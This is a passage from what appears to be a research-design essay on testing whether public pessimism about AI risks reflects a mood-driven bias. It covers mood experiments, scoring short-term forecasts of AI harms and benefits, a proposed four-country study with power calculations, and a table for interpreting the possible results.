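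The calculation works only if the event affects views of AI through mood alone. A war is unsuitable because armies use AI, and a pandemic is unsuitable because it changes how people use technology. Even an earthquake may push stories about AI off the front page, which could lower estimates and hide the effect of gloom. People who answer a survey late also tend to be harder to reach than those who answer early. As a check, researchers can pretend that the event happened a week earlier and see whether an "effect" still appears.

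### Questions with answers soon

Natural and laboratory experiments on mood can't show whether people are now too pessimistic about AI. To test that, researchers need to compare people's forecasts with outcomes. They could ask people how likely various smaller harms and benefits are within two years, such as a cyberattack by AI agents that closes a hospital, or the approval of a drug that AI designed. Half of the questions should be about harms and half about benefits.

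A forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome. Pessimism is measured as the average error on harms minus the average error on benefits, divided by two. The sum of the two averages, divided by two, measures how much change the forecasters expected compared with what happened. All figures below are in percentage points.

| Error on harms | Error on benefits | Pessimism | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
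| +10 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| +10 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| −10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| −10 | +10 | −10 | 0 |

The bias hypothesis predicts the first row, a belief that AI will change everything would produce the second, and the last shows excessive optimism.

Whoever chooses the questions can bias the result. After a month of alarming news, the harms that come to mind may be unusually likely to happen again. A better method is to collect a long list of possible questions and draw from it at random. The harms and benefits in the questions should also depend on similar abilities, so that unexpectedly fast or slow progress in AI affects both.

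A forecaster who is right about hospitals and drugs may be wrong about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions was almost unrelated to how concerned they were about long-term risks. Short-term scores are therefore better evidence of whether a group leans toward optimism or pessimism than of which members to trust on catastrophe.

### A combined study

One study could use most of these methods. It would recruit 1,500 adults in each of the United States, Germany, Japan and Kenya, plus several hundred AI researchers.

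Two weeks before the experiment, the adults would rate their own worry and that of Ana, Ben and Chloe, estimate the risks of unrelated technologies and of burglary, and answer questions about how AI works. On the day of the experiment, half of them would recall a sad event and half an ordinary day. Within each half, some would read that the ambulance system is an AI, and the rest would read that it is a staffed office. After estimating the chance of more than 15 errors, the adults would forecast 20 short-term events, drawn at random from a list of 60 harms and 60 benefits. The AI researchers would make only the short-term forecasts.

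The researchers should publish the questions, the planned analysis and the smallest effect they care about before collecting data. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people in four groups, set that smallest effect at 0.15 standard deviations. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. If d is 0.15, that is about 700 per group, or 1,400 per country, so recruiting 1,500 per country leaves some room for exclusions. The whole sample could also be enough to detect whether gloom affects estimates for the AI more than estimates for the staff, if the difference is at least 0.15 standard deviations.

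An effect of that size is small but not trivial. If people's estimates of a disaster's probability vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2 in log odds, gloom would raise a 5 percent estimate to about 6.6 percent.

Adding questions would make the short-term test more precise than recruiting more people, which would help little because everyone would be forecasting the same events. If about a fifth of the events happen, independently of one another, asking about 60 harms and 60 benefits would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a pessimism score of 10 points. A score of 3 points would probably go undetected.

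| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Gloom raises estimates for the AI more than for the staff, and people in an ordinary mood have a pessimism score above zero | Good support for the bias hypothesis |
| Gloom raises estimates for the AI and the staff equally | General gloom affects judgment, but pessimism about technology is not the reason |
| Gloom raises estimates, but people in an ordinary mood have a score near zero | Mood can distort judgments of AI, but there is no sign of a large bias now |
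| Gloom has no effect, and the score is above zero | People are too pessimistic for some other reason |
| The score is near zero, but people overestimate both harms and benefits | People expect AI to change things too quickly |
| The score is below zero | People are too optimistic, and should raise their estimates of harm or lower their estimates of benefit |

Different groups could fall in different rows. If the American public had a pessimism score of +10 and AI researchers had a score of −10, advice to worry less would improve the public's forecasts but worsen the researchers'.
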